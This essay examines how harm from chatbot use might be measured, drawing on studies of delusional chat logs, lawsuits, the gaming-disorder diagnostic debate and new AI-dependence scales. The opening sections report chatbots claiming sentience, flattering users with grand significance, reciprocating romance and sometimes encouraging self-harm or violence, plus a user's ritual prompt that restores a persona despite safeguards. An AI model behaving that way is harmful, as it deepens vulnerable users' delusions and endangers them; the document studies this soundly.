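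About 15.5 percent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21.2 percent of its messages and gave the user or their ideas grand significance in 37.5 percent. Moore and colleagues checked by hand every message that the model had labeled as suicidal or violent, and confirmed that 69 expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to help after 56.4 percent of these messages and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9 percent. It discouraged violence after 16.7 percent of 82 violent messages. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, 17 percent and 33.3 percent.

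In these conversations, when a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. But the romantic messages may not have caused the longer conversations, because users who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely both to declare love and to keep talking.

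One user's log also shows that a pattern can persist across sessions even when the product remembers nothing. The user wanted to keep a particular personality in the chatbot despite its safeguards, and asked it for a ritual message that would restore the personality. The user then pasted the message into each new conversation, improving it each time. Resetting the chat history would not have stopped this, because the user supplied the message each time.

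Another participant began by having the chatbot write fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. The early exchanges in such a case could be acceptable. A reviewer would have to decide when the same kind of sentence stopped being part of a story, and that may depend entirely on what the user had come to believe.

These logs differ from the weekly quarrel in most respects, though. They contain thousands of replies that a per-response rule could reject, including declarations of love, claims of consciousness and endorsements of delusions. If those replies drove the spirals, better enforcement of existing rules would have prevented much of the harm. Most of the chats with an identifiable model were with GPT-4o, which developers have since replaced with models that do much better on such tests.

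The sample can't show whether harm also develops from acceptable replies. Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusion, so they would have left out someone who slowly withdrew from friends while receiving sensible answers. They also had no comparison group. Testing whether grand compliments predict delusion would require transcripts from equally heavy users who stayed well, and those people have no reason to join a support group.

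### Patients and lawsuits

The worst outcome in the collection was the suicide of a user, who died while exchanging messages with the chatbot. The user had come to believe that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, had declared love for the chatbot, and had spoken of having to kill the company's employees. The transcript shows what each side wrote and in what order. Journalists had investigated and confirmed the events described in some participants' logs. But the researchers had no official diagnoses, and the logs often covered only part of a person's use.

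Clinical reports have the opposite gap. Moore and colleagues cite two studies in which clinicians had examined the patients but the researchers did not analyze the transcripts. One is a case report by Pierre and colleagues on one patient's delusional experience with a chatbot. The other is a review by Olsen and colleagues that searched a large number of psychiatric case notes and found 38 patients for whom chatbot use may have been harmful. A psychiatrist can establish that a patient is psychotic and discussed the delusion with a chatbot, but without the messages it is hard to tell whether the chatbot strengthened the belief, argued against it or did neither.

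In a lawsuit, a court can consider messages alongside medical records and testimony. Two deaths drew particular attention. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, had used Character.AI, and his mother sued the company in 2024. Adam Raine, aged 16, had used ChatGPT. In November 2025, two legal organizations filed seven further suits against OpenAI, alleging dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide.

It is established that the two boys had used these products and died, but it is alleged that the products caused or contributed to their deaths. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that OpenAI denied responsibility in a wrongful-death suit over an American teenager, saying that ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help. Both sides could be quoting the same record accurately. In the 19 transcripts, the chatbots often discouraged self-harm and sometimes encouraged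 it, and a long enough history can contain many examples of each.

A settlement would not show what caused the harm, since a company may pay to avoid a trial. Even a verdict would resolve only a legal question about one person's case, such as whether a product was defective or a company negligent. It would not show how many other users had similar conversations without being harmed.

That number matters because some users would have become ill anyway. If one adult in 5,000 developed psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots, 800 million users would include 160,000 such people. Many would have long chat records full of delusions, and some of those records would show a chatbot agreeing. A chatbot could still have made some of these people worse, but the transcripts alone would not prove it.

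### Joining the records

Each source has part of what an investigator needs:

| Record | Known population | Follows individuals | What happened to the person | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weekly figures | Weekly ChatGPT users | No | Not measured | None |
| Phang and colleagues | Voice users | Up to three months | One survey, for some | Random sample of voice users |
| Sharma and colleagues | One week of Claude conversations | No | Only what users mentioned in the chat | None |
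| Moore and colleagues | None | Often for months | Harm reported by users or families | None |
| Lawsuits | None | Often for months | Death or other injury | None |

Researchers can use the logs to measure how common a pattern is and to see what came first within a conversation. They can use individual cases to connect a sequence of messages to a serious outcome, and so learn what to look for. To find out whether ten weeks of reassurance isolates people, a developer would need to measure the same users repeatedly, draw them from a known population, and compare them with similar people who received less reassurance.

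A model could estimate the outcome from the messages themselves by judging how lonely or depressed a user seems. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such predictions can fail to measure what they are meant to and are only weak approximations unless researchers validate them properly. Using them to measure dependence is especially risky, because a user who stops mentioning friends may have lost them or may have started asking about other topics, such as spreadsheets.

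Asking people directly would be more reliable. OpenAI has linked survey answers to the chat records of about 400 users, but it surveyed them only once. If it asked a random sample of users, with their consent, the same questions about friends, sleep and work every few months, it could find out whose lives had changed and then examine their conversations from before the change.

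## The dispute over gaming disorder

A company that regularly surveyed its users about friends, sleep and work would still have to decide which answers indicated harm. Psychiatrists have faced a similar decision about video games. A single evening of play does not ruin a life, but some people keep playing until they fail at school or lose a job. Researchers have argued publicly since 2016 over when such play should be classified as a disorder.

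The American Psychiatric Association and the World Health Organization (WHO) have each written a definition of gaming disorder. The association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). The WHO publishes the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD), which health services use to record illness.

### The two definitions

In the DSM's fifth edition (2013), the American Psychiatric Association listed "internet gaming disorder" as a condition for further study, which falls short of an official diagnosis. *Exploring the prevalence of gaming disorder and Internet gaming disorder* sets out its nine criteria:

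1. preoccupation with gaming
2. withdrawal symptoms
3. tolerance, meaning a need to play more and more
4. failed attempts to stop or cut down
5. loss of interest in other hobbies or activities
6. excessive play despite its negative consequences
7. deceiving others about gaming
8. playing to escape or relieve a bad mood
9. risking or losing a relationship, job or educational opportunity

A person must meet at least five of these nine criteria within twelve months. The definition's opening words, which *Game Addiction Scale Assessment Through a Nationally Representative Sample* quotes, also require "clinically significant impairment or distress". This requirement matters because the list alone is permissive. Of the 256 ways to meet five or more criteria, 93 leave out the ninth, the only one about losing a relationship, a job or an education.

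ICD-11 defines gaming disorder by fewer features, but a patient must have all of them. WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists impaired control over gaming, growing priority for gaming until it takes precedence over other interests and daily activities, and continued or increasing play despite negative consequences. The pattern must also significantly impair family life, education, work or another important area, and would normally have lasted at least a year. The ICD text, as Silicon Republic quotes it, allows a shorter period if the patient meets every requirement and the symptoms are severe.

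| | DSM-5 | ICD-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Condition for further study | Official diagnosis |
| Features needed | Any five of nine | All three |
| Impairment | Impairment or distress | Significant impairment |
| Period | Twelve months | Normally twelve months |
| Tolerance, withdrawal, deception, escape | Count towards the five | Not among the criteria |
| Hours of play | No number | No number |

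A retired man who plays fifty hours a week but sleeps well and sees his grandchildren has no disorder under either definition. A student who plays twenty hours might have one if she has missed a term of classes and repeatedly failed to cut down. *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11*, a review by Musetti, Floros and colleagues (2025), says that frequent gaming alone should not lead to a diagnosis. It also describes a comparison by Yen and colleagues in which ICD-11 had the higher threshold, mainly because it emphasizes impairment.

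A clinician could not apply either definition to a single session of play, because both require knowing about a year of the person's behavior and about their life outside gaming.

### Whether gaming causes the impairment

WHO prepared its definition of gaming disorder at yearly meetings that began in 2014 and involved 66 experts from 25 countries. In November 2016, 26 scholars wrote to WHO asking it to drop the proposal. *Scholars’ open debate paper on the World Health Organization ICD-11 Gaming Disorder* (Aarseth, Bean and colleagues, 2017) published that letter. Many of the same people made their case again in *A weak scientific basis for gaming disorder* (van Rooij, Ferguson and colleagues, 2018).

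The critics accept that some people play intensively and function badly, but they doubt that the first causes the second. A depressed teenager may play all night because he can't face school, in which case the depression explains both the gaming and the absences. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore suggest treating the depression or anxiety first and seeing whether the gaming problem goes away. If it usually does, they argue, doctors may not need a separate diagnosis.

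Defenders of the diagnosis answered by comparing gaming to drinking. In *Including gaming disorder in the ICD-11*, Rumpf, Achab and colleagues (2018) point out that people may start drinking to cope with depression or trauma and then become dependent. The trauma should be treated, but by then the drinking may be doing the most damage to the patient's life, and it can prevent other treatment from working. Psychiatrists once regarded addiction as secondary to other disorders too, and the DSM recognized substance-use disorders as independent conditions only in 1980.

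A habit can begin as coping and still become a disorder, as the alcohol example illustrates, so the simplest version of the objection fails. But the example doesn't show that gaming develops in this way. Rumpf and colleagues also cite research linking excessive gaming to smaller volumes of gray and white matter in the brain, but such a link can't establish whether the difference came before the gaming.

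Researchers could help settle the dispute with a trial that takes patients who have both depression and a gaming problem, randomly assigns which problem to treat first, and compares which order helps more. Neither side reported such a trial. In one later study that Musetti and colleagues describe, Ferguson and colleagues analyzed data on 3,034 adolescents in Singapore and concluded that gaming symptoms were better understood as a consequence of other disorders, notably mood disorders and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. They based that conclusion on a statistical model of observational data, so confounding could still explain the result.

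The ICD-11 definition of gaming disorder is difficult to apply because it requires impairment that results from the gaming, so every diagnosis includes a judgment about cause. A clinician can ask whether a patient's grades fell before or after the all-night sessions began, and what happened during a holiday without a console. A questionnaire that covers only symptoms and school performance does not assess cause.

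### Criteria from gambling and drugs

Aarseth and colleagues also objected that psychiatrists had borrowed the criteria from gambling and substance use. It may be normal for regular players to think about games all day, play to cheer themselves up and lie to their parents about how long they play. Deception is an especially odd symptom in teenagers, because whether they lie depends partly on how strict their parents are.

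Expert opinion later moved towards the critics on this point. *Expert appraisal of criteria for assessing gaming disorder* (Castro-Calvo and colleagues, 2021) reports a Delphi study, in which a panel rates proposals over several rounds until it reaches a preset level of agreement. After three rounds, 29 international experts with clinical or research experience of gaming disorder agreed that tolerance and deception had little diagnostic value, and that tolerance and playing to escape a bad mood could not distinguish problematic from non-problematic gaming.

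The panel judged the ICD-11 guidelines much more favorably, agreeing that every feature was valid and clinically useful except declining interest in activities other than gaming. Musetti and colleagues suggest that this feature failed because people's interests vary so much anyway. For example, switching hobbies from chess to a new video game is not a sign of illness.

The findings show how an enthusiast could reach the DSM's cut-off of five symptoms. She might think about the game at work, play longer than she used to, understate her hours to her husband, play to relax after a bad day and have given up tennis. The panel doubted four of these five signs, and Aarseth and colleagues had already criticized the other, preoccupation. She would not have the impairment or distress that the DSM's opening clause requires, but a survey that only counts symptoms would classify her as disordered.

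A Delphi study can show only what the panel believes, and people who have built careers on gaming disorder may be more likely to find its criteria useful. Some support for two of the ICD features comes from players. Musetti and colleagues describe work by Adamkovic and colleagues on 2,846 young adults who play games and 746 people who play competitively. Loss of control and continued play despite problems were central to most of the patterns among symptoms, and these patterns did not differ significantly with time spent playing.

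The complaint about borrowing still applies to ICD-11 in another form. WHO left out the symptoms that fit games worst but kept the addiction model. Its criteria for gaming disorder and gambling disorder are essentially identical, without a clear justification, according to a review by Floros and Mylona that Musetti and colleagues cite.

### Enthusiasts and stigma

Some people who play a great deal may resemble problem cases on a list of symptoms, yet they do not seem to suffer significant impairment from gaming. Van Rooij and colleagues cite studies of representative samples in which these "highly engaged" players made up between 1.1 and 10.9 percent of gamers.

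Such a checklist can easily flag more enthusiasts than people with a disorder. Suppose that out of 1,000 players, 10 have a disorder and 60 are enthusiasts whose lives are going well. If the checklist flags 9 of the 10 and 20 of the 60, only 9 of the 29 people flagged (31 percent) have a disorder. A clinician then asks all 29 whether gaming has seriously damaged their work, health or relationships. If 8 of the 9 and 2 of the 20 say yes, 8 of the remaining 10 have a disorder. A cut-off based on hours would perform worse than the checklist, because enthusiasts and people with a disorder both play for long hours.

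*Functional impairment matters in the screening and diagnosis of gaming disorder*, a 2017 reply to the critics, defends ICD-11 mainly on the grounds that it explicitly requires functional impairment, which is supposed to prevent doctors from treating healthy players as ill. This is a good defense of clinical diagnosis. It is less reassuring about surveys, newspapers and worried parents, all of which van Rooij and colleagues argue the diagnosis will reach.

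Aarseth and colleagues feared harm to children as well as embarrassment. They described "gaming-addiction camps" where children endured military discipline, with no evidence that it worked and with reports of abuse. Those camps already existed when they wrote to WHO, so the ICD diagnosis cannot have created them. The diagnosis could still make such camps seem medically legitimate, or give regulators a standard for closing them.

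Rumpf and colleagues reply that many established diagnoses carry a risk of stigma. A diagnosis of binge eating disorder might stigmatize people who simply eat a lot, but removing it would harm patients with a dangerous illness. The comparison is fair, but whether the benefits outweigh the harms depends on how many people each decision would affect, and the two sides had no agreed numbers for gaming.

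Both sides also appealed to caution. Van Rooij and colleagues wanted WHO to wait for better evidence, while Rumpf and colleagues invoked the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay prevention. A general preference for caution doesn't settle the dispute, because the critics wanted to avoid labeling healthy people and the defenders wanted to avoid turning sick people away.

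### The argument from clinical need

WHO's supporters had evidence from patients, which their opponents largely lacked. Rumpf and colleagues report that the number of specialized services for internet-related disorders in Germany quadrupled between 2008 and 2015. At Geneva University Hospital, demand for help with gaming doubled in five years. At a Hong Kong treatment center, cases related to excessive gaming rose by more than 60 percent in one year. Many of the patients had trouble with self-care, concentration or attending school.

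These figures show that people want help, but not how much the underlying problem has grown, because new clinics and news coverage also bring in patients. They also don't separate gaming disorder from depression accompanied by heavy gaming. Van Rooij and colleagues add that people can get help without a diagnosis, just as couples and parents consult family therapists without being diagnosed with a "family disorder".

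But Rumpf and colleagues warn that without a diagnosis, health insurers may refuse to cover treatment, and clinicians may then specialize in something else. Van Rooij and colleagues concede that a diagnosis may be financially practical, but object that one could say the same about almost any social problem. The figures are therefore strong grounds for providing services and reasonable grounds for some official category, but weak evidence that the category describes a distinct illness.

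Rumpf and colleagues also attribute much of the disagreement to professional background, since many critics study media or games and most defenders work in medicine or public health. The difference may explain why each side found its own view obvious, though it doesn't show which is right. Clinicians meet players whose lives have gone wrong, while media researchers mostly survey healthy students and schoolchildren. The American Psychological Association was also divided. Its addiction division welcomed the WHO decision, according to *Sharpening the focus on gaming disorder*, while a group from its media psychology division issued a statement against it.

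### How many people have it

The early estimates came mostly from convenience samples, such as members of online gaming forums, which may exaggerate the problem. *Internet Gaming Disorder* (Przybylski, Weinstein and Murayama, 2017) used four large samples from North America and Europe, and found that the DSM criteria worked reasonably well as a measure but that only 0.3 to 1.0 percent of people qualified. *Internet Gaming Disorder Within the DSM-5 Framework*, a letter in reply, called the study timely but urged caution in interpreting it. Van Rooij and colleagues cite the 2017 study as evidence that the symptoms alone had no direct link to health over time.

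Stevens, Dorstyn and colleagues (2020), in *Global prevalence of gaming disorder*, combined 53 studies with 226,247 participants in 17 countries and estimated the prevalence of gaming disorder at 3.05 percent. When they kept only studies with stricter sampling, the estimate fell to 1.96 percent, with an interval from 0.19 to 17.12 percent. Applied to 2 billion players, that interval would run from about 4 million to 340 million people. The choice of questionnaire accounted for 77 percent of the variation in the estimates, and lower cut-off scores produced higher estimates.

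The *Corrigendum to Stevens, Dorstyn, Delfabbro & King* corrected a mistake in the analysis by removing two studies that had classified players by percentile instead of using the standard cut-off of five criteria out of nine. The overall estimate dropped to 2.96 percent. A percentile rule that flags the top 5 percent of scores will flag about 5 percent of any population, even one in which everybody is well. A chatbot company that defined problematic use as the heaviest 1 percent of use would have the same problem.

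Newer results still depend heavily on method. Kim (2021), in *Prevalence of gaming disorder*, found lower rates in larger and better studies. PsyPost's *More than 6% of young adults suffer from internet gaming disorder* reports a pooled estimate of 6.1 percent for young adults and signs that journals had published alarming results more readily than unremarkable ones. The two camps have moved closer on prevalence. Przybylski signed the 2016 letter against the diagnosis, and Daniel King, one of Stevens's co-authors, has advised WHO on gaming disorder, but both teams concluded that earlier research had probably overstated how common it is.

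### People who move in and out

A rate can stay stable while the people it counts change, as with OpenAI's weekly figures. Musetti and colleagues describe a study by Hong and colleagues in which the proportion of participants with gaming disorder was similar at the start and at follow-up, but the diagnosis had changed a year later for 60.4 percent of those who had it at the start. Loss of interest in other activities and loss of control were the least stable criteria. Hong and colleagues suggest that this instability may be due to the large number of mild cases in their sample, which may vary more over time.

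If most mild cases change within a year without special effort, a clinic that treats them will appear successful whatever it does. This instability is also a reason for the twelve-month requirement, which excludes people who play heavily only during a bad winter or in the month after a major release. But someone can fail a year of school before qualifying. *Diagnostic and Classification Considerations Regarding Gaming Disorder* discusses an earlier category, "hazardous gaming", modeled on hazardous drinking, which could be useful for prevention. It would include people who have not yet come to harm, so it couldn't exclude enthusiasts by requiring impairment.

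### Where the diagnosis stands

The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, approved ICD-11 in May 2019, and it took effect in January 2022. ICD-11 classifies gaming disorder as a disorder due to addictive behaviors. In November 2025, Musetti and colleagues still described the American category as provisional.

The critics had predicted that a formal category would lead researchers to produce questionnaires instead of examining whether the disorder was real, while the defenders expected it to stimulate better research. Both predictions were partly right. Musetti and colleagues report progress in diagnostic tools and a shift from disputes about logic towards data. But *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use* finds that definitions remain inconsistent and that most of the evidence comes from measuring people only once, which is a poor way to study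 a disorder diagnosed from a year of behaviour. Little is also known about how doctors perceive and manage the condition, according to *Health Care Providers and Internet Gaming Disorder* (2026).

### The game's share of the problem

A diagnosis of gaming disorder describes the patient, not the game. None of the criteria in either manual covers how the game works, such as whether it charges for random rewards or penalizes players who take a day off. A patient who plays chess online may therefore receive the same diagnosis as one who plays a game that resembles a slot machine.

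The dispute over coping did little to correct this, because both sides located the trouble in the player, the critics as depression and the defenders as addiction. Van Rooij and colleagues did mention alluring game mechanics as a possible cause, but as one of several questions the field had not resolved.

The games industry focused on the majority of its customers. Video Games Europe's *Statement on WHO ICD-11 List and the Inclusion of Gaming* (2018) says that more than 2 billion people enjoy games "safely and sensibly" and that the evidence for the disorder is highly contested. Both statements can be true even if a small proportion of players come to serious harm.

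King (2018), in *Comment on the Global Gaming Industry's Statement on ICD-11 Gaming Disorder*, accuses the industry of using an academic dispute to avoid responsibility. The critics the industry quoted had acknowledged that some people's gaming is related to problems in their lives. King argues that companies have a duty to reduce harm whether or not researchers accept the diagnosis, particularly when a minority of customers accounts for a disproportionate share of use and revenue. He calls for more ethical standards of game design.

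That position has the advantage of not depending on the causal dispute. Even if every troubled player was depressed before their gaming became a problem, a company could still avoid designs that make it harder for depressed people to stop. But King's letter does not identify which designs do this or how much changing them would help.

Companies could investigate whether a game's design harms players by comparing games rather than patients. Suppose that 2 percent of one game's players develop serious impairment, compared with 0.2 percent of similar players of another game. The first game's design would be an obvious possible cause, and the company could test this by randomly giving some players a version without the suspected feature. Musetti and colleagues report that scholars have called for the industry to work with mental health researchers on large sets of playing data, though mainly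 to distinguish disordered from healthy players. The same data, combined with surveys of how players are doing, could also help distinguish harmful games from harmless ones.

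## Applying diagnostic criteria to chatbot use

Neither psychiatric manual lists a disorder of chatbot use, but ICD-11 has a residual code for other addictive behaviors. *The Problematic Behaviour Scale (PBS-5)*, a Swiss study of screening questions, suggests that this code could cover behaviors such as compulsive shopping and problematic social media use. A doctor might use it for a patient who can't stop talking to a chatbot. Whether that would make sense depends on how well the criteria for gaming disorder describe harmful chatbot use.

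### A scale built from the gaming criteria

In *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) rewrote the DSM's nine criteria for internet gaming disorder as questions about generative AI. They drew up 40 questions using older scales, twelve interviews and two focus groups, and surveyed 1,508 adults in China and the United States. They kept 31 questions, then chose the one that best represented each criterion. The final scale includes, for example, a question about whether people have "tried to reduce [their] use of GenAI, but failed" in the past year. A second sample of 1,426 people answered this version.

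Factor analysis tests whether answers vary together as they would if one or more underlying traits influenced them. The nine answers fitted a single trait fairly well, with a fit index of 0.948, where 0.90 is the usual minimum. Sun and colleagues then looked for groups of people with similar patterns of answers and found four. The highest-scoring group, 5 to 10 percent of participants, scored high on all nine questions.

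Preoccupation and using AI to escape from problems were the most common symptoms, but they were only weakly connected to the others. Tolerance, withdrawal, failed attempts to cut down, distraction and serious problems at school or work were more closely linked. Sun and colleagues suggest that problematic use starts with escape and preoccupation, although a survey taken at one time can't show which symptom came first.

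They conclude that problematic AI use resembles an "emotionally vulnerable" type of gaming disorder, in which anxious or depressed people play to escape, and that functional reliance does not drive it. The evidence for the emotional part is reasonable. Scores correlated with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (0.52), rumination (0.40) and stress (0.30), and people in the highest group felt more emotionally connected to AI.

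The evidence against functional reliance is much weaker. Scores correlated at 0.27 with using AI for emotional support, but also at 0.23 with creative use, 0.22 with repetitive tasks and 0.19 with professional tasks. None of the four uses predicted which group a person belonged to once the analysis included the other variables. Sun and colleagues also point out that skill with AI made little difference, but skilled programmers can depend on an assistant as much as unskilled ones.

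The size of the highest group is uncertain too. In the second sample, it included 15 percent of the Americans and 4 percent of the Chinese participants. But 80 percent of the Chinese participants were in the two middle groups, compared with 32 percent of the Americans, so the Americans may just have been more willing to choose extreme answers. The scale passed only some of the tests of whether it works the same way in both countries.

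### Separating tasks from companionship

Another scale, *LLM-D12* (2025), is based on the view that dependency is not necessarily dysfunctional. Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues surveyed 526 regular users in Britain, using half of the sample to look for groups of related questions and the other half to check the result. They found two groups of six questions. One measures instrumental dependency, which means relying on a language model for decisions and tasks, and the other measures relationship dependency, which means treating it as a companion.

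Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*, repeated the test with 386 users in Spain. A model with two kinds of dependency fit the answers much better than a model with one, although one measure of its fit was poor (an error of 0.10, above the common limit of 0.08). The two kinds correlated at about 0.57, so many people who scored high on one did not score high on the other. Tran and colleagues object that most other scales combine the two, so someone who wants to work faster and someone who is lonely can get the same "problematic use" score.

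People with high instrumental scores may be handing over tasks strategically rather than to avoid thinking. Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026) suggest this explanation in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale*, having found no association between dependency and how much people enjoy thinking.

A doctor can't use any of this to decide who needs help. The British and Spanish studies included only people who used a model almost daily or felt they depended on it, so they can't show how common dependency is. Some other scales, including the eight-question one in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, have no clinical cut-off.

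### The case against "ChatGPT addiction"

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, argue that researchers should not call heavy chatbot use an addiction. They write that new technologies have repeatedly caused moral panics, especially when people adopted them suddenly, and that researchers have treated everyday habits as illnesses before. Smartphones are an example. The review *Problematic Mobile Phone and Smartphone Use Scales* found that 38 percent of the scales it covered claimed to measure "addiction", although neither diagnostic manual recognized such an addiction.

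By early 2025 there were at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all based on criteria for substance use. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues say that calling a behavior addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment. They say research on chatbots had not provided that evidence, and warn that a premature label could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

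Sun and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They fault earlier scales for assuming addiction from the start and for using small samples, and they call what they measure "problematic use". But they argue that this use has addictive potential, partly because it correlates with distress and impairment. Their evidence of impairment is largely correlations with feeling uncomfortable or insecure about technology, which are attitudes. The question directly about serious problems at school or work had the lowest average score of the nine.

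Vasiliu (2026), a psychiatrist, responds to the critics in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*. Vasiliu agrees that the evidence doesn't support a formal diagnosis, but wants clinicians to watch for patients whose lives are suffering. The review tentatively defines problematic use by four features: loss of control, functional impairment, emotional reliance, and continued use despite known harm.

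Emotional reliance, here meaning using a chatbot to manage one's mood or cope with distress, is a doubtful addition. The expert panel on gaming disorder agreed that playing to escape a bad mood could not distinguish problematic from ordinary gaming. Requiring all four features for a diagnosis would also exclude a student who fails her course because she can no longer write without an assistant, unless she used it for comfort too.

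Cause and effect are as uncertain for chatbot use as for gaming. In a study Vasiliu describes, Huang and colleagues surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice, a semester apart. Anxiety and depression predicted later AI dependence, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This supports the critics, although one semester may be too short for the harm to show.

Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues are right that the scales don't establish an addiction. But few researchers have examined impairment directly, so chatbots may still harm some people.

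### The risk of circular reasoning

Researchers can report rates of AI addiction without testing whether AI use can be an addiction. Suppose a researcher takes a list of addiction symptoms, replaces "gaming" with "AI" and surveys a thousand people. By choosing these questions, the researcher has already assumed that AI use can be an addiction. People who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others, so the researcher reports a reliable scale of AI addiction. A second researcher uses the scale, finds that 8 percent of students score high, and concludes that 8 percent are addicted.

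Vasiliu calls this risk "conceptual tautology". *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies and similarly found that most scales "presuppose rather than test" that problematic AI use has the structure of a behavioral addiction. One study took seven of its questions from a scale for fast-food addiction.

Good reliability statistics don't solve the problem. The usual one, Cronbach's alpha, depends only on the number of questions *k* and, in its standardized form, their average correlation *r*:

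alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Tran and colleagues report an alpha of 0.89, which is what twelve questions give when their average correlation is 0.40. A high alpha means that the answers correlate with each other, whatever the questions are about, so twelve questions about enthusiasm for gardening could have an equally high alpha.

Diagnosis by clinical interview can be circular in the same way. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of the DSM-5 internet gaming disorder framework for clinical diagnosis*, applied the gaming criteria to social media. Psychiatrists interviewed teenagers and their families, and checked phone records when the two disagreed about screen time. Each of the four ICD-11 requirements identified all 81 patients with problematic use, but a teenager had to meet all four to join the patient group, so no other result was possible.

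The comparison with 81 regular users who had no diagnosis is more informative. Of these, 32 were preoccupied with social media, but only 12 had some functional impairment. Even that comparison makes the criteria look better than they are, because all the patients used social media for at least 40 hours a week and the study excluded anyone with another psychiatric disorder. It therefore left out the disputed cases, such as a depressed teenager who is online all night.

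To avoid circular reasoning, researchers need an outcome that the questionnaire doesn't measure. They could check whether high scorers later fail more courses than equally depressed students with low scores, or find it harder to stop using the chatbot for a week when asked to.

### Heavy use at work

A hypothetical programmer used an assistant for twenty minutes a day last year and now uses it for six hours a day because her company has reorganized its work around AI. She thinks about it on the train, planning what to ask next. She feels insecure when the service is down because she has a deadline. She has tried to use it less, but couldn't keep up with her colleagues. She doesn't tell her clients about it, and she wishes her subscription allowed more use.

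She could truthfully report preoccupation, withdrawal, failed attempts to cut down, deception and tolerance. Those are five of the nine symptoms, the DSM's minimum for internet gaming disorder, yet she is doing well. A survey that only counted symptoms would count her as a case, along with the gaming enthusiast described earlier.

Tolerance makes some sense as a criterion for drug addiction, because the user needs more of the drug to get the same effect. A programmer who uses more AI because the tool improved and her job changed gets more done, so her increased use doesn't show tolerance. Preoccupation is also a poor criterion, since people think about whatever they work on. Vasiliu cites a survey of 248 students in Zimbabwe that reported an average of 18.3 AI interactions a day as compulsive checking, but an ordinary afternoon of coding can include more than that.

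Thinking about a product a great deal may be weak evidence of addiction, even when people use it for pleasure. Ciudad-Fernández later led a study of more than 190,000 young social media users. Diari València's *UV debunks myth about social media* reports that the study concluded that loss of control was the warning sign, and that long hours or thinking about an app on waking did not by themselves make someone addicted.

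### The ICD-11 requirements one by one

ICD-11 avoids most of these problems by leaving out tolerance and withdrawal and requiring impairment. The table shows where someone could find evidence that a chatbot user meets each requirement. It lists duration separately, along with the judgment that the use caused the impairment.

| Requirement | One reply | One conversation | The account's history | The person or those around them |
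|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired control | No | Only if the user mentions failing to stop | Partly: closing the account and returning, or staying long after saying goodnight | Yes |
| Growing priority over other activities | No | Only if the user mentions giving something up | Partly: use spreading into hours of sleep or work | Yes |
| Continuing or increasing use despite harm | No | Only if the user describes the harm | Partly: a report of harm followed by the same or heavier use | Yes |
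| Significant impairment | No | Only in the user's own account | Only what the user has mentioned | Yes, ideally with school, work or health records |
| Normally about a year | No | No | Yes, for this product | Roughly, and across products |
| Impairment results from the use | No | No | Partly: whether use rose before or after the trouble began | Partly: even a clinician may be unsure |

The first column is empty because every requirement concerns the user's behavior, and a reply is the assistant's behavior. Even a manipulative or otherwise bad reply cannot show that the user has lost control. A per-response policy could use the definition only if someone had already assessed the user and given the system the result.

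The account's history is most useful for establishing the order of events, such as whether someone began chatting until 4 a.m. before or after losing a job. It doesn't show the reasons for the behavior. Someone who returns after closing an account may have failed to quit or just changed their mind, and someone who chats at 4 a.m. may work nights. Ben and Carl, the users described earlier who sent identical messages, would have identical histories even though only Carl still sees his friends.

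Asking people is also imperfect, because a user who is ashamed may play down the problem and an anxious parent may exaggerate it. The interviews by Xie and colleagues are a good model because they combined both accounts with records. Such interviews are practical for a clinic but not for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

The criteria for gaming disorder provide a usable definition of compulsive chatbot use, as long as somebody can ask about the user's life. Impaired control and significant impairment apply well to chatbot use. Requiring the pattern to last a year is a sensible default for identifying a habit, but that is far too long to wait in an emergency.

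### Harms outside the addiction model

A student can lose the ability to program while using an assistant for ten minutes a day, without feeling an urge to use it more. Dagnino and colleagues cite evidence that students with AI tools solved more problems correctly but understood the concepts less well. *Development of the GAI Dependence Scale* links dependence on generative AI more closely to critical thinking and creativity than to the anxiety and depression associated with phones.

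Questionnaires are a poor way to measure the loss of a skill. The scale by Yankouskaya and colleagues includes the statement "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions", but people can become less confident while their skill stays the same, and they can lose a skill without noticing. The right measure is a test without AI, repeated over time and compared with the results of similar people who kept practicing. Someone would also have to decide whether the skill still matters to the person, since few people regret being unable to calculate square roots by hand.

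**Narrowed belief.** A user who talks to a chatbot every week about a quarrel with a friend may sleep well, keep a job and meet none of the criteria for a disorder, yet become unable to imagine that the friend had a point. Researchers could ask such users every few months to explain a dispute from the other side, and have raters who know nothing about their AI use judge the answers. They would need a comparison group, because people also become more certain about old quarrels without using a chatbot.

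**Reinforced delusion** can develop in days and may require urgent care. The case report *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* describes a patient under heavy stress who at first found comfort in a chatbot. The patient's use later became hard to control and entangled with pathological beliefs. The report states that it can't establish causality, and the patient had also withdrawn socially and slept badly. An addiction score would capture the loss of control but not the delusion. To evaluate the delusion, a clinician would need to assess how firmly the patient holds the belief, whether evidence could change it, and what the patient might do because of it.

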